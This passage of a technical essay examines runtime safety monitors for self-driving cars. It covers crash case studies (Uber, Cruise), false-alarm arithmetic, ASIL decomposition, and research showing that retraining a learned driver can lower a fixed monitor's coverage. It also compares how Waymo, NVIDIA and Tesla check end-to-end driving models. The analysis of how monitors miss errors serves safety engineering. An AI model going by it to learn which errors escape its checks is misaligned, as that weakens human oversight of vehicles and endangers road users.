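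After the crash, Uber let the Volvo system stay on, kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed maximum braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber told investigators, according to Fortune, that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car was about 75 metres away at that point. It could have stopped in 57 metres by braking at 3.5 m/s², which is no harder than ordinary cruise control brakes.

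### How often a wrapper may be wrong

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since false braking can cause rear-end collisions. A monitor also makes so many decisions that even a small error rate produces frequent interruptions. At 10 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 200 checks, or every 20 seconds on average, if the errors are independent.

A more tolerable target might be one false intervention in 1,000 hours of driving. The wrapper makes 36 million checks in that time, so its false intervention rate has to be about 3 in 100 million checks. Even then, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving 12 hours a day would brake for no reason about 12 times a day.

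No learned detector comes with evidence of such a rate on single images, so engineers use persistence checks, which make the wrapper wait for several alarms in a row. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the wrapper requires k consecutive alarms, the average number of checks before a false intervention is

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)).

The table applies this to the 0.5% detector at 10 checks a second.

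| Alarms required in a row | Average time between false interventions | Added delay | Distance covered meanwhile at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | none | none |
| 2 | 67 minutes | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | 223 hours | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 4 | 45,000 hours | 0.3 s | 9 m |

Requiring four alarms in a row would meet the target with plenty to spare, but it would delay braking by 0.3 seconds, which also lengthens the safe following distance. Meeting the target depends on false alarms being independent, however, and a metal plate that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector still raises false alarms on 0.5% of checks overall, but each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next check. A wrapper that waits for four in a row would then brake unnecessarily about every four and a half minutes, instead of once in 45,000 hours.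 Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last on real roads as well as how often they occur.

Persistence checks also delay correct alarms, and an unreliable detector makes the delay longer than the table suggests. A detector with an independent 50% chance of recognising a real obstacle on each check needs 30 checks on average to produce four alarms in a row. That takes three seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres. Something similar happened in Tempe, where each change of label erased the evidence gathered so far. A monitor that counted how often the laser scanner found any object approaching the car's lane, whatever its label, could have kept that evidence.

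Waiting one second to confirm an alarm matters little when a collision is five seconds away, but uses up most of the remaining time when it is 1.2 seconds away. The wrapper can shorten the wait as the remaining time shrinks. It can also respond to the first alarm with a warning or gentle braking, and brake hard only once the alarm is confirmed. A needless warning only annoys the driver. Braking at 3.5 m/s² for one second slows the car by about 13 km/h and endangers the traffic behind much less than an emergency stop.

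### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. To avoid it, the car would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had tracked both her and the Nissan and could have treated the situation as dangerous much earlier. They agree that, after the impact, an attentive human driver would not have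 driven on without finding out what had happened.

The car's fallback depended on the type of collision. A serious frontal impact called for an emergency stop in place, whereas a less severe one called for pulling over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser scanners that fed the collision detector picked up little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane wrongly, so after being stationary for about a twentieth of a second it set off to look for a place to stop.

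The pedestrian's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, and a cruder safeguard responded by putting the car into a degraded state, which brought it to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the crash belongs to the class of harm that ISO 21448 covers. The car ended up stable and stopped, which meets the EU's definition of a minimal risk condition even though the pedestrian was underneath it.

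The car pulled over using the same picture of the scene that had just proved wrong. After a collision, a wrapper should treat its information about the space next to and under the car as unreliable, and keep the car stopped until independent evidence shows that moving is safe. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff to pull over. By the time they connected, it was already pulling over, and one of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. Waiting for them would have kept one lane of a street with a 40 km/h limit blocked for a little longer.

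Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, because they had obstructed traffic and emergency crews, which had already strained its relations with the city. The case for moving is stronger on a motorway. After a light scrape at 100 km/h, a car that waits in its lane for remote staff exposes its passengers to the traffic behind. But a car that pulls over at once may drag someone it has failed to detect. A rule based only on whether an impact occurred cannot distinguish a light scrape from a collision that traps someone. Sensors under the car could, if engineers can show that they reliably detect a trapped person.

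## How far a wrapper can stand in for trust in the AI

If a wrapper prevents nearly every crash that the main controller would otherwise cause, a carmaker may conclude that the controller's reliability hardly matters. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls such protections around an unsafe learned component "safety nets". Salay and Czarnecki suggest using them when rigorous development cannot make the component safe or would cost too much.

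### The substitution argument

The argument rests on a multiplication. Let h be the rate at which the main controller would crash the car if nothing intervened, and let c be the wrapper's coverage, which is the share of those crashes that the wrapper prevents. Leaving aside crashes that the wrapper itself causes, the car crashes at the rate

h × (1 − c).

Suppose the main controller would crash once every 10,000 kilometres on its own and the wrapper's coverage is 99.9%. The car then crashes once every 10 million kilometres. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a crash. Testing the main controller and the wrapper separately seems to require much less driving. The main controller would have to drive about 30,000 kilometres without a dangerous error, and the wrapper would have to catch all of about 3,000 simulated errors.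 The carmaker could also keep retraining the main controller, since the wrapper, and apparently its coverage, would stay the same.

The conclusion follows if four premises are true:

1. The monitor recognises a dangerous error early enough to act.
2. The fallback has a safe response to it.
3. The monitor and the main controller fail independently.
4. Coverage, once measured, stays valid when the main controller changes.

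Crashes have shown that an automated car can recognise an emergency too late or respond to it wrongly. Uber's test car in Tempe recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Cruise's car in San Francisco pulled over when the safe response was to stay put.

Independence is also doubtful, because both components may fail in the same hard situations. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits this idea to Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose the monitor and the main controller each fail in one situation out of 1,000, but all these failures occur in the hardest 1% of situations, where each component fails 10% of the time. When the main controller fails, the situation must be a hard one, so the monitor has a 10% chance of failing too. Coverage is then 90%, rather than the 99.9% it would be if the failures were independent.

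Engineers do not need to assume that the wrapper and the main controller fail independently if they measure the wrapper's coverage on the controller's actual errors, because the result then includes any tendency to fail together. But the result applies only to the controller they tested, so the argument depends on coverage not falling when the controller is retrained.

### ASIL decomposition

Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), formalizes the argument. ASIL decomposition lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement into two redundant ones, usually at lower levels, and assign them to separate elements of the design. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a thesis from a project with the truck maker Scania, lists the permitted splits. An ASIL D requirement can become one at C and one at A, or two at B. At any level, one element can also keep the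 full ASIL while the other drops to QM.

Cost is a large part of a wrapper's appeal, since *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that commercially viable systems need to limit the number of high-ASIL elements. For learned components, there may be no alternative. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies no other way to lower such a component's ASIL once the hazard analysis has set it.

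The standard attaches two conditions. First, each element must be able to fulfill the original requirement by itself, as *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) explains. Second, the elements must be sufficiently independent, and engineers have to support this with an analysis of dependent failures. If they cannot, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

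A requirement that the car must not drive into an obstacle in its lane might be rated ASIL D. Splitting it into two ASIL B requirements would force the carmaker to develop a neural network to ASIL B without the complete specification that the standard assumes. The practical choice is to develop the wrapper to ASIL D and leave the main controller at QM. On paper, the wrapper then fully replaces trust in the AI, because the main controller needs no special safety measures for that requirement.

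A wrapper can justify a lower ASIL for the main controller only if it meets the whole safety requirement alone. Perception Simplex's guarantee does not cover a child running into the road, for example, so engineers cannot use it to lower the main controller's ASIL for that case.

Decomposition also leaves out the errors that matter most for learned perception. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, says the method is meant for systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and not for random hardware failures. It adds that companies have not always applied the method as intended. ISO excludes the "nominal performance" of systems from this part of the standard, so a network that misreads a scene without malfunctioning falls largely under ISO 21448. An ASIL grades how rigorously developers work, so a carmaker can satisfy both conditions without learning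 whether its wrapper prevents 60% of crashes or 99.9%.

### Why coverage belongs to a pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that a checker's coverage, the share of errors it catches, depends on the program it checks as well as on the checker. In their example, a program calculates sin(x), and one of the checker's rules raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1. Suppose one version of the program sometimes returns 1.3. The checker catches every such error, so coverage is 100%. The programmers then fix that bug but introduce another, which sometimes makes the program return 0.5 when the answer is close to 1. The checker accepts 0.5, so coverage falls to zero, although the checker hasn't changed and the new version may err less often.

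The same can happen on the road. Suppose a car drives 90,000 kilometres on dry roads and 10,000 in rain, and its wrapper prevents 99% of the crashes that the main controller would cause on dry roads but only 50% of those it would cause in rain. The table compares three versions of the main controller over that distance.

| Main controller | Dangerous errors, dry | Dangerous errors, rain | Coverage | Crashes |
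|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 10 | 73% | 5.1 |
| Dry-road errors fixed | 0 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Dry-road errors fixed, three new errors in rain | 0 | 13 | 50% | 6.5 |

Fixing the dry-road errors nearly halves the total but hardly changes the number of crashes, because the wrapper was already catching almost all of those errors. The version with three new errors in rain makes 32% fewer dangerous errors than the original but has 28% more crashes.

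The example also illustrates a mistake that Popov and Strigini warn against. If engineers measured coverage separately in the dry and in the wet, then averaged the results by distance driven, they would get 94% and predict 1.1 crashes for the original version instead of 5.1. The correct average weights each condition by the number of dangerous errors the main controller makes in it, and those weights change with retraining.

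Popov and Strigini find that a change to the main program can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Only changes that correct some failures without introducing new ones are certain to make the whole system safer. A programmer who corrects one line of code can sometimes argue that the fix meets this condition, but developers who retrain a network cannot, because retraining adjusts weights throughout it.

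This undermines the saving in test distance. If the main controller makes one error per 10,000 kilometres, collecting 3,000 of them on the road to measure coverage takes 30 million kilometres, the same distance as the direct test. Engineers save distance only if they stage the errors themselves, for instance by deleting a vehicle from the main controller's list of obstacles, as Perception Simplex did. Staged errors are good for finding faults in a wrapper, but they measure its coverage only if they resemble the main controller's real errors in kind and proportion.

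Engineers can make that case for some faults. For example, they can measure how well a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation, which produces the same mix of faults more quickly. Popov and Strigini see no comparable justification when the faults are design errors in software, and a machine-learned driver's errors are at least as hard to sample.

### Retraining a simulated driver

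Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a single neural network drove a car through the streets. The network learned by trial and error, and the team saved it at five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5. The monitor was a hand-written program that used lidar, which the network did not use. It tracked objects from one scan to the next and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an object ahead.

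The team set four difficulty levels. The easiest had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both. Each level had 150 starting points and four random variations of each trip, which made 2,400 scenarios for each of the five versions.

Each version first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor could have braked at any time, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, leaving the team unable to tell whether the monitor would have handled it.

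| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 / C5 | Coverage, C2 / C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 / C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.192 / 0.220 |

In the row with more vehicles, C2 alone crashed 0.69 times per kilometre. The monitor prevented 75% of those crashes, leaving 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.173 per kilometre. C5 alone crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, 26% less than C2, but the monitor prevented only 60% of its crashes. That left 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 per kilometre, 18% more than with C2. If the carmaker had assumed that the monitor would still prevent 75% of crashes, it would have expected 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.128 and concluded that C5 was an improvement. Averaged over the four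 levels, that assumption understates C5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

C5 was the safest of the five versions at every level without the monitor, but C2 was the safest at every level with it. A carmaker that compared only the main controllers would therefore have released the wrong one. Training still helped overall, since C5 crashed less often than C1, C3 or C4 when all of them had the monitor.

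The drop in coverage is clearer than the rise in crashes. Each version drove 600 trips per level, and each trip could end in at most one crash. With more vehicles, C2 and the monitor therefore had no more than 150 crashes and C5 no more than 240. Chance alone would typically shift the ratio of two such counts by about 10%, so an 18% increase at one level is suggestive but not conclusive. The average increase over all four levels, 13%, is harder to attribute to chance because it is based on four times as many trips.

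Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated driver was immature, crashing every 1 to 3.5 kilometres without the monitor, so a commercial system might behave differently. All five versions came from one training run, so the study does not show how often further training would produce such a reversal. No one seems to have directly repeated the study with a more mature driver by late 2026.

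In the experiment, the monitor could prevent crashes but could not cause them by braking needlessly, as one on a real road could. This probably makes the monitor look better than it would be in traffic. With C5, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.8% of its checks at the two levels with extra vehicles, twice the rate with C1. At ten checks a second, that is about one false alarm every 12 seconds. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a main controller might learn bold manoeuvres that would be safe if the monitor did not brake partway through.

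Retraining inside a wrapper can also improve the main controller. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a study outside the car industry, a neural controller learned from new examples while the backup was in charge, and became safer and slightly better at its job. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the effect of retraining depends on which errors it removes and which it adds. But Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alarms could reduce coverage further. That seems likely, since the main controller would learn to avoid the errors that the monitor catches.

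### Testing the whole car after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that carmakers have to assess the main controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned component. They acknowledge that this is much more work than the separate assessments many engineers recommend.

A new version of the main controller makes the car safer only if it reduces the controller's own crash rate by a larger factor than it increases the share of crashes the wrapper misses. In the row worked through above, the crash rate fell by a factor of 1.35, but the missed share rose from 25% to 40%, a factor of 1.6, so the car became less safe. With a better wrapper, even a small drop in coverage can outweigh the improvement. If coverage starts at 99.9% and retraining makes dangerous errors ten times rarer, the car becomes less safe once coverage drops below 99%. Engineers would struggle to notice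 a change of that size, because a good main controller makes few errors from which to measure it.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures that apply to the monitor and the learned model as a unit. "Safety gain" compares the system with and without the monitor, "residual hazard" is the danger that remains compared with an ideal model, and "availability cost" is what is lost in normal operation when the monitor intervenes. In the CARLA experiment, the safety gain in heavy traffic fell from 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.31 with C5, and the residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Residual hazard is the better guide for choosing between versions, because a small safety gain may only mean that the main controller caused little danger for the monitor to prevent.

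Repeating the direct road test for every update is impractical. A thousand cars driving 12 hours a day at an average of 40 km/h would need about two months to cover 30 million kilometres, so a carmaker that retrained its network monthly would replace each version before finishing the test. Engineers can test updates faster in simulation by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios, each with the wrapper active, and looking for trips that only the old version completed. This can find new failures only in scenarios the engineers thought to include, and its accuracy depends on how well the simulator reproduces the sensors.

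### What defenders of wrappers can reply

The monitor made every version in the experiment safer, so falling coverage is no reason to leave a wrapper out. As long as the wrapper causes no crashes itself, the car can never crash more often than the main controller would alone, and that upper limit falls as the main controller improves. But a carmaker that relies on this limit is relying on the main controller's own record, and the wrapper was supposed to make that unnecessary.

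Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, provide a stronger reply. They developed it from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where a simple hard-wired system backs up protection software of about 100,000 lines. Instead of estimating how often the simple component fails, they estimate the probability p that it has any flaw at all. If the main controller commits violations at rate h, the rate at which violations get past the monitor is at most

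h × p.

Whether the monitor contains a flaw is fixed, so an error by the main controller does not make a flaw more or less likely. For given values of h and p, engineers can therefore multiply the two without assuming that the components fail independently. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a flawed monitor misses every violation, so it needs no coverage figure that could go out of date after retraining. Retraining changes h but not p.

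With one violation every 10,000 kilometres and a 1% chance that the monitor is flawed, the bound is one missed violation per million kilometres. That figure averages a 99% chance that the monitor misses nothing with a 1% chance that it could miss everything, in which case every car in the fleet has the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for failures of anything the two components share, such as sensors.

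False alarms are harder to bound because they come from the monitor alone, so a reliable main controller doesn't make them rarer. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be acceptable for missed violations, but that false alarms may require one in a million unless their consequences are mild. A car that brakes gently until it has confirmed an alarm can tolerate a higher chance of a flaw than one that always brakes as hard as it can.

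The reply also depends on the monitor checking the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby see no credible way to estimate the probability that a monitor's rules are perfect.

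For a car, this means separating the errors that the wrapper's guarantee covers from those it does not. If the main controller makes covered errors at rate h₁ and other dangerous errors at rate h₂, and shared mechanisms cause failures at rate m, the crash rate is at most

m + h₁p + h₂.

For Perception Simplex, h₁ would include overlooking a stationary lorry, and h₂ would include misjudging a child who runs into the road, misreading a gesture or drifting out of the lane. Suppose h₁ is one per 10,000 kilometres, p is 1% and h₂ is one per 100,000 kilometres. Leaving m aside, covered errors then contribute at most one crash per million kilometres, and uncovered errors up to ten. A carmaker in this position would gain little from more work on proving the monitor correct, and more from extending the guarantee to moving obstacles or making the main controller more reliable where the guarantee does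 not apply. It would have to measure h₂ again after each retraining, because the main controller's total errors can fall while those outside the guarantee rise.

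## End-to-end driving models with and without a separate checker

Perception Simplex catches an overlooked lorry by comparing the obstacles it detects with the main controller's list, which works only if the main controller produces a list. An end-to-end model may not produce one, because it is a single learned network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, often with few intermediate outputs that engineers can read.

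Older driving software works in stages. One program lists the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. Engineers can test each stage separately. Marco Pavone, a researcher at NVIDIA, which sells driving software, says that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can no longer build a safety case for the whole system from checks on its parts. The industry is adopting these systems anyway. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) trace the shift at Tesla, Rivian and NVIDIA, and report that several manufacturers planned to introduce supervised versions, which the driver has to watch, from 2026.

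### Checking the path

If the model outputs only a planned path, the checker has to judge that path. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h plans to hold its speed for the next three seconds, covering 42 metres, and a van is parked in its lane 35 metres ahead. A checker with its own lidar finds that the path runs through the van and rejects the path. It can do this without determining whether the model overlooked the van or misjudged the distance. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road after a half-second delay, it stops in 31 metres, before reaching the van.

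At 100 km/h the same method fails. A three-second path covers 83 metres, but the car needs 110 metres to stop, so by the time the path touches the van it is too late to brake to a stop before reaching it. If the model had also put out a list of the objects it detected, the checker could have found that the van was missing from the list as soon as its own sensors picked the van up. Without an object list, either the model has to plan further ahead or the checker has to require that every path end in a state from which the car can stop. A model that puts out only steering and pedal commands is even harder to check, because the checker must first predict the path. Musau and colleagues did this by assuming that the commands would stay fixed, and their wrapper often intervened needlessly.

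Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) suits a separate checker for an end-to-end model, because its formulas work regardless of how the planner arrived at a path. The formulas use assumptions about how hard other drivers might brake, and a standard from the engineering body IEEE, to which NVIDIA contributed, deals with assumptions of this kind.

Some developers instead try to make the driving model's decisions easier to understand. NVIDIA describes a version of its Alpamayo driving model that returns a written explanation with each path, which can help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Motional, a robotaxi developer, has worked with MIT on a network that makes the internal reasoning of such models easier to interpret. These tools are useful for finding faults but are a poor basis for a runtime check. If the same network plans the path and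 writes the explanation, the explanation will probably omit any cyclist the network overlooked when planning.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says the company uses these outputs to validate the car's behaviour while it drives. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov makes the point that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has.

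A separate onboard layer then checks every path the model proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, this layer is also based on AI. It tests paths against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any that violate them or risk a collision.

This falls short of the Simplex idea of a checker simple enough to prove correct. The layer may also not be independent of the model, because the part of the model that plans the path also produces signals for validating it. If the layer relies on the model's own list of objects, it will miss any pedestrian the model leaves off that list. Waymo does not explain in either post what else the layer uses, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

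Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also reinforce its head start. Waymo is well placed to know, but the claim comes without figures for how its cars would drive if nothing checked their paths.

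### NVIDIA's two stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. The system is Level 2, so a driver supervises both. NVIDIA expected it on American roads by the end of 2026.

NVIDIA's managers give two accounts of how the car chooses between the stacks. Ralf Herrtwich, who heads its automotive software in Germany, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack filters the paths the learned model proposes. It can check whether they are safe to drive, even though it would never have generated some of them itself. According to TechInformed, chief executive Jensen Huang described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns control to the simpler stack when the system is not confident in a situation.

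The confidence test and the path filter catch different failures. If the model fails to detect a white trailer across the road, it may still be entirely confident, and a confidence test would leave it in control of the car. A path filter would stop the car if the classical stack detected the trailer. The confidence test is needed when a scene is strange but no rule is about to be broken. The two accounts may describe parts of one design, since Huang also listed the evaluator and the classical software as separate items, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026).

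"Classical" applies mainly to the planning. NVIDIA's safety report describes modular driving software with more than 20 neural networks, used mostly for perception. If the safety stack uses the same kind of perception, engineers can prove that it rejects a path through an obstacle it has detected, but not that it will detect the obstacle.

Herrtwich estimated that the filter rejects perhaps 2% of paths, and expected this to fall to 0.2% after a few more versions. That drop could mean that the model makes a tenth as many mistakes. It could also mean that its remaining mistakes are ones the classical stack does not recognise, as in the CARLA experiment, where further training removed the errors that the monitor was good at catching. Some rejections will also be false alarms. Herrtwich said the classical stack drives correctly but not always comfortably, and it may reject a path that a good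 driver would take.

A separate rule-based stack has the practical advantage that its rules can change without retraining the AI model. Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, says in *Level 4 self-driving cars may come to Europe next year* (Davies, 2026) that the company does not rely on the model alone. NVIDIA uses the same model worldwide and adapts the rule-based stack to each country.

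### The argument for a single learned system

Tesla used to build its software in modules, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that this made debugging much easier. He says the company gave up the modular approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his examples, in which a car may have to choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, or judge whether animals at the roadside are about to cross. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network learns human values by training on human driving.

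In a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy also criticizes the interface between the perception, prediction and planning modules as "ill-defined". An object list includes only what a programmer thought to include, such as a pedestrian's position and speed, and leaves out the glance over the shoulder that shows she is about to step out. A single network can learn to keep whatever information helps it drive.

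Wayve, a British developer, has built end-to-end driving models from the start. Fortune (2025) describes its system as designed to respond as human drivers do to complex situations that fixed rules might not cover. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says he wants one model that can drive many kinds of car "without needing onerous infrastructure", such as detailed maps. Axios lists Waabi among the companies developing such networks, which the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning.

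Much of this is a good argument for learning to drive from data, but not against checking the result. In the puddle example, a car that swerves around the puddle at 30 km/h and spends four seconds in the oncoming lane covers 33 metres in that time, and a car coming the other way at 50 km/h covers 56. A checker can therefore require at least 89 metres of clear road, plus a margin, without having to assess whether the puddle was worth avoiding. The network still chooses among paths after the checker removes the dangerous ones. Engineers can add the checker after the network has learned, so it doesn't interfere with training.

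The animal example supports Tesla's case better. If a deer is grazing by the road, the network may have learned that it will probably stay there. A checker that assumes the deer could leap out at any moment has to slow the car for every deer, and one that predicts the deer's behaviour needs a learned model of its own.

### Runtime checks at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, has runtime protections. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for European approval, lists driver monitoring and system limits among what it calls safety pillars. The car warns an inattentive driver with growing urgency and slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. The same document reports how often automatic emergency braking activates while FSD is driving, so the emergency brake stays switched on. Uber's test car in Tempe lacked this backup because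 Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking system.

An emergency brake is a narrow checker because it reacts to an impending collision, whereas Waymo's layer and NVIDIA's filter check a path before the car follows it. FSD uses eight cameras to monitor the road, and if the emergency brake depends on the same cameras, glare could blind both systems.

Tesla reports 74 to 84% fewer emergency braking activations per mile with FSD than when people drive its cars with the same active safety features. It presents this as a sign of fewer near-collisions, which is plausible, but activations would also fall if the emergency brake missed the same hazards as FSD. Suppose human drivers make ten dangerous errors over some distance and the brake reacts to eight, leaving two crashes. Over the same distance, FSD makes four errors, two of them because the cameras missed something. The brake depends on the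 same cameras, so it reacts only to the other two errors. Activations fall by 75%, but there are still two crashes. Crash counts are therefore better evidence, and Tesla publishes those too.

Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". In 2024 the company described an "Emergency Reflex" that could draw on additional sensors. Understanding AI found no details of how the safety sub-system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it can overrule the driving model or is part of it.

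Some of the disagreement is about authority limits. Tesla argues that FSD's planning, a continuous probabilistic optimisation, is incompatible with rule-based, deterministic regulation. It asked for exemptions from UN Regulation 171, including permission to exceed the limits on lateral acceleration and, in some traffic, the detected speed limit. As support, Tesla reports that FSD reaches 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration 55 to 75% less often than human drivers do. This figure could also support keeping the cap, which would have little effect if the system seldom needs to exceed it. How much the cap matters depends on whether the remaining cases are brisk cornering or swerves that prevent a crash, and a simple count does not distinguish them.

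Tesla also wanted FSD to be allowed to start manoeuvres after warning the driver about inattention. Tesla points out that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes in which the driver, the main check on the model, may not have been watching.

### What scale can validate

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whose miles count as evidence of safety. Tesla recorded 1.9 billion miles with FSD on its current hardware in North America in 2025, including about 704 million in the third quarter. At that quarter's rate, the fleet drives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about five weeks, so a single carmaker may now be able to test each new version on the road. But Tesla's miles only measure how safe FSD is with a driver ready to correct it. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving,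 because people handle situations that would otherwise reveal its weaknesses.

Tesla reports that FSD has 40 to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than people driving Teslas with active safety features. It compares the two on the same type of road, which matters because 63% of FSD miles are on highways, against 46% of manual miles. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers tend to take over in heavy rain, some of the hardest miles on each type of road count as manual driving.

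There is less data from Europe. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to FSD. By the formula for failure-free miles, this rules out only rates of such collisions above about 3.8 per million miles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD after more than 1,000 of its own test runs. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 cars then drove about 24 million kilometres without any relevant incidents. At the American fatality rate of 2013, human drivers would cover about six times that distance per death, so the figure is weak evidence about fatal crashes. RDW attributes the system's safety to continuous, strict monitoring of the driver. It also warns that the approved software differs from the American version, so evidence from one does not simply carry over to the other.

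### What the investigations add

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations. Some cars had driven through red lights and others against the direction of travel, according to Carrier Management (2025). Automatic emergency braking would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction, because there is nothing to hit. A checker that compared the car's planned path with traffic law could stop it, if it detected the light correctly.

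Another NHTSA investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. By March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Tesla had developed an update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine. A checker using the same cameras would not necessarily have done better, but one with radar or lidar might have, though fog also weakens lidar.

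Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency had not established that they do. The allegation shows why general permission to exceed the speed limit is hard to grant. Keeping up with traffic may be sensible on a motorway, but outside a school a fixed limit tied to a map and a clock would be easy to enforce.

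None of these investigations gives an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Waymo's record does not show that a validation layer solves the problem either. Its layer checks compliance with traffic laws, but KQED reported that three of its cars entered an active freeway closure. Davies reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars struggled with dead traffic lights and some passengers were stuck at them. A path check can approve a bad path because it lacks a fact about the road, and it cannot supply a good path when the model does not produce one.

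### Experiments with a rule-based layer

Unlike fleet records, controlled experiments can compare the same model with and without a checker. Bansal and colleagues' wrappers kept the end-to-end model TransFuser++ from hitting a parked obstacle, but the team had staged the model's failure. TransFuser++ outputs lanes and obstacles as well as a path, and Synergistic Simplex used the lanes, which a model that outputs only a path would not have supplied.

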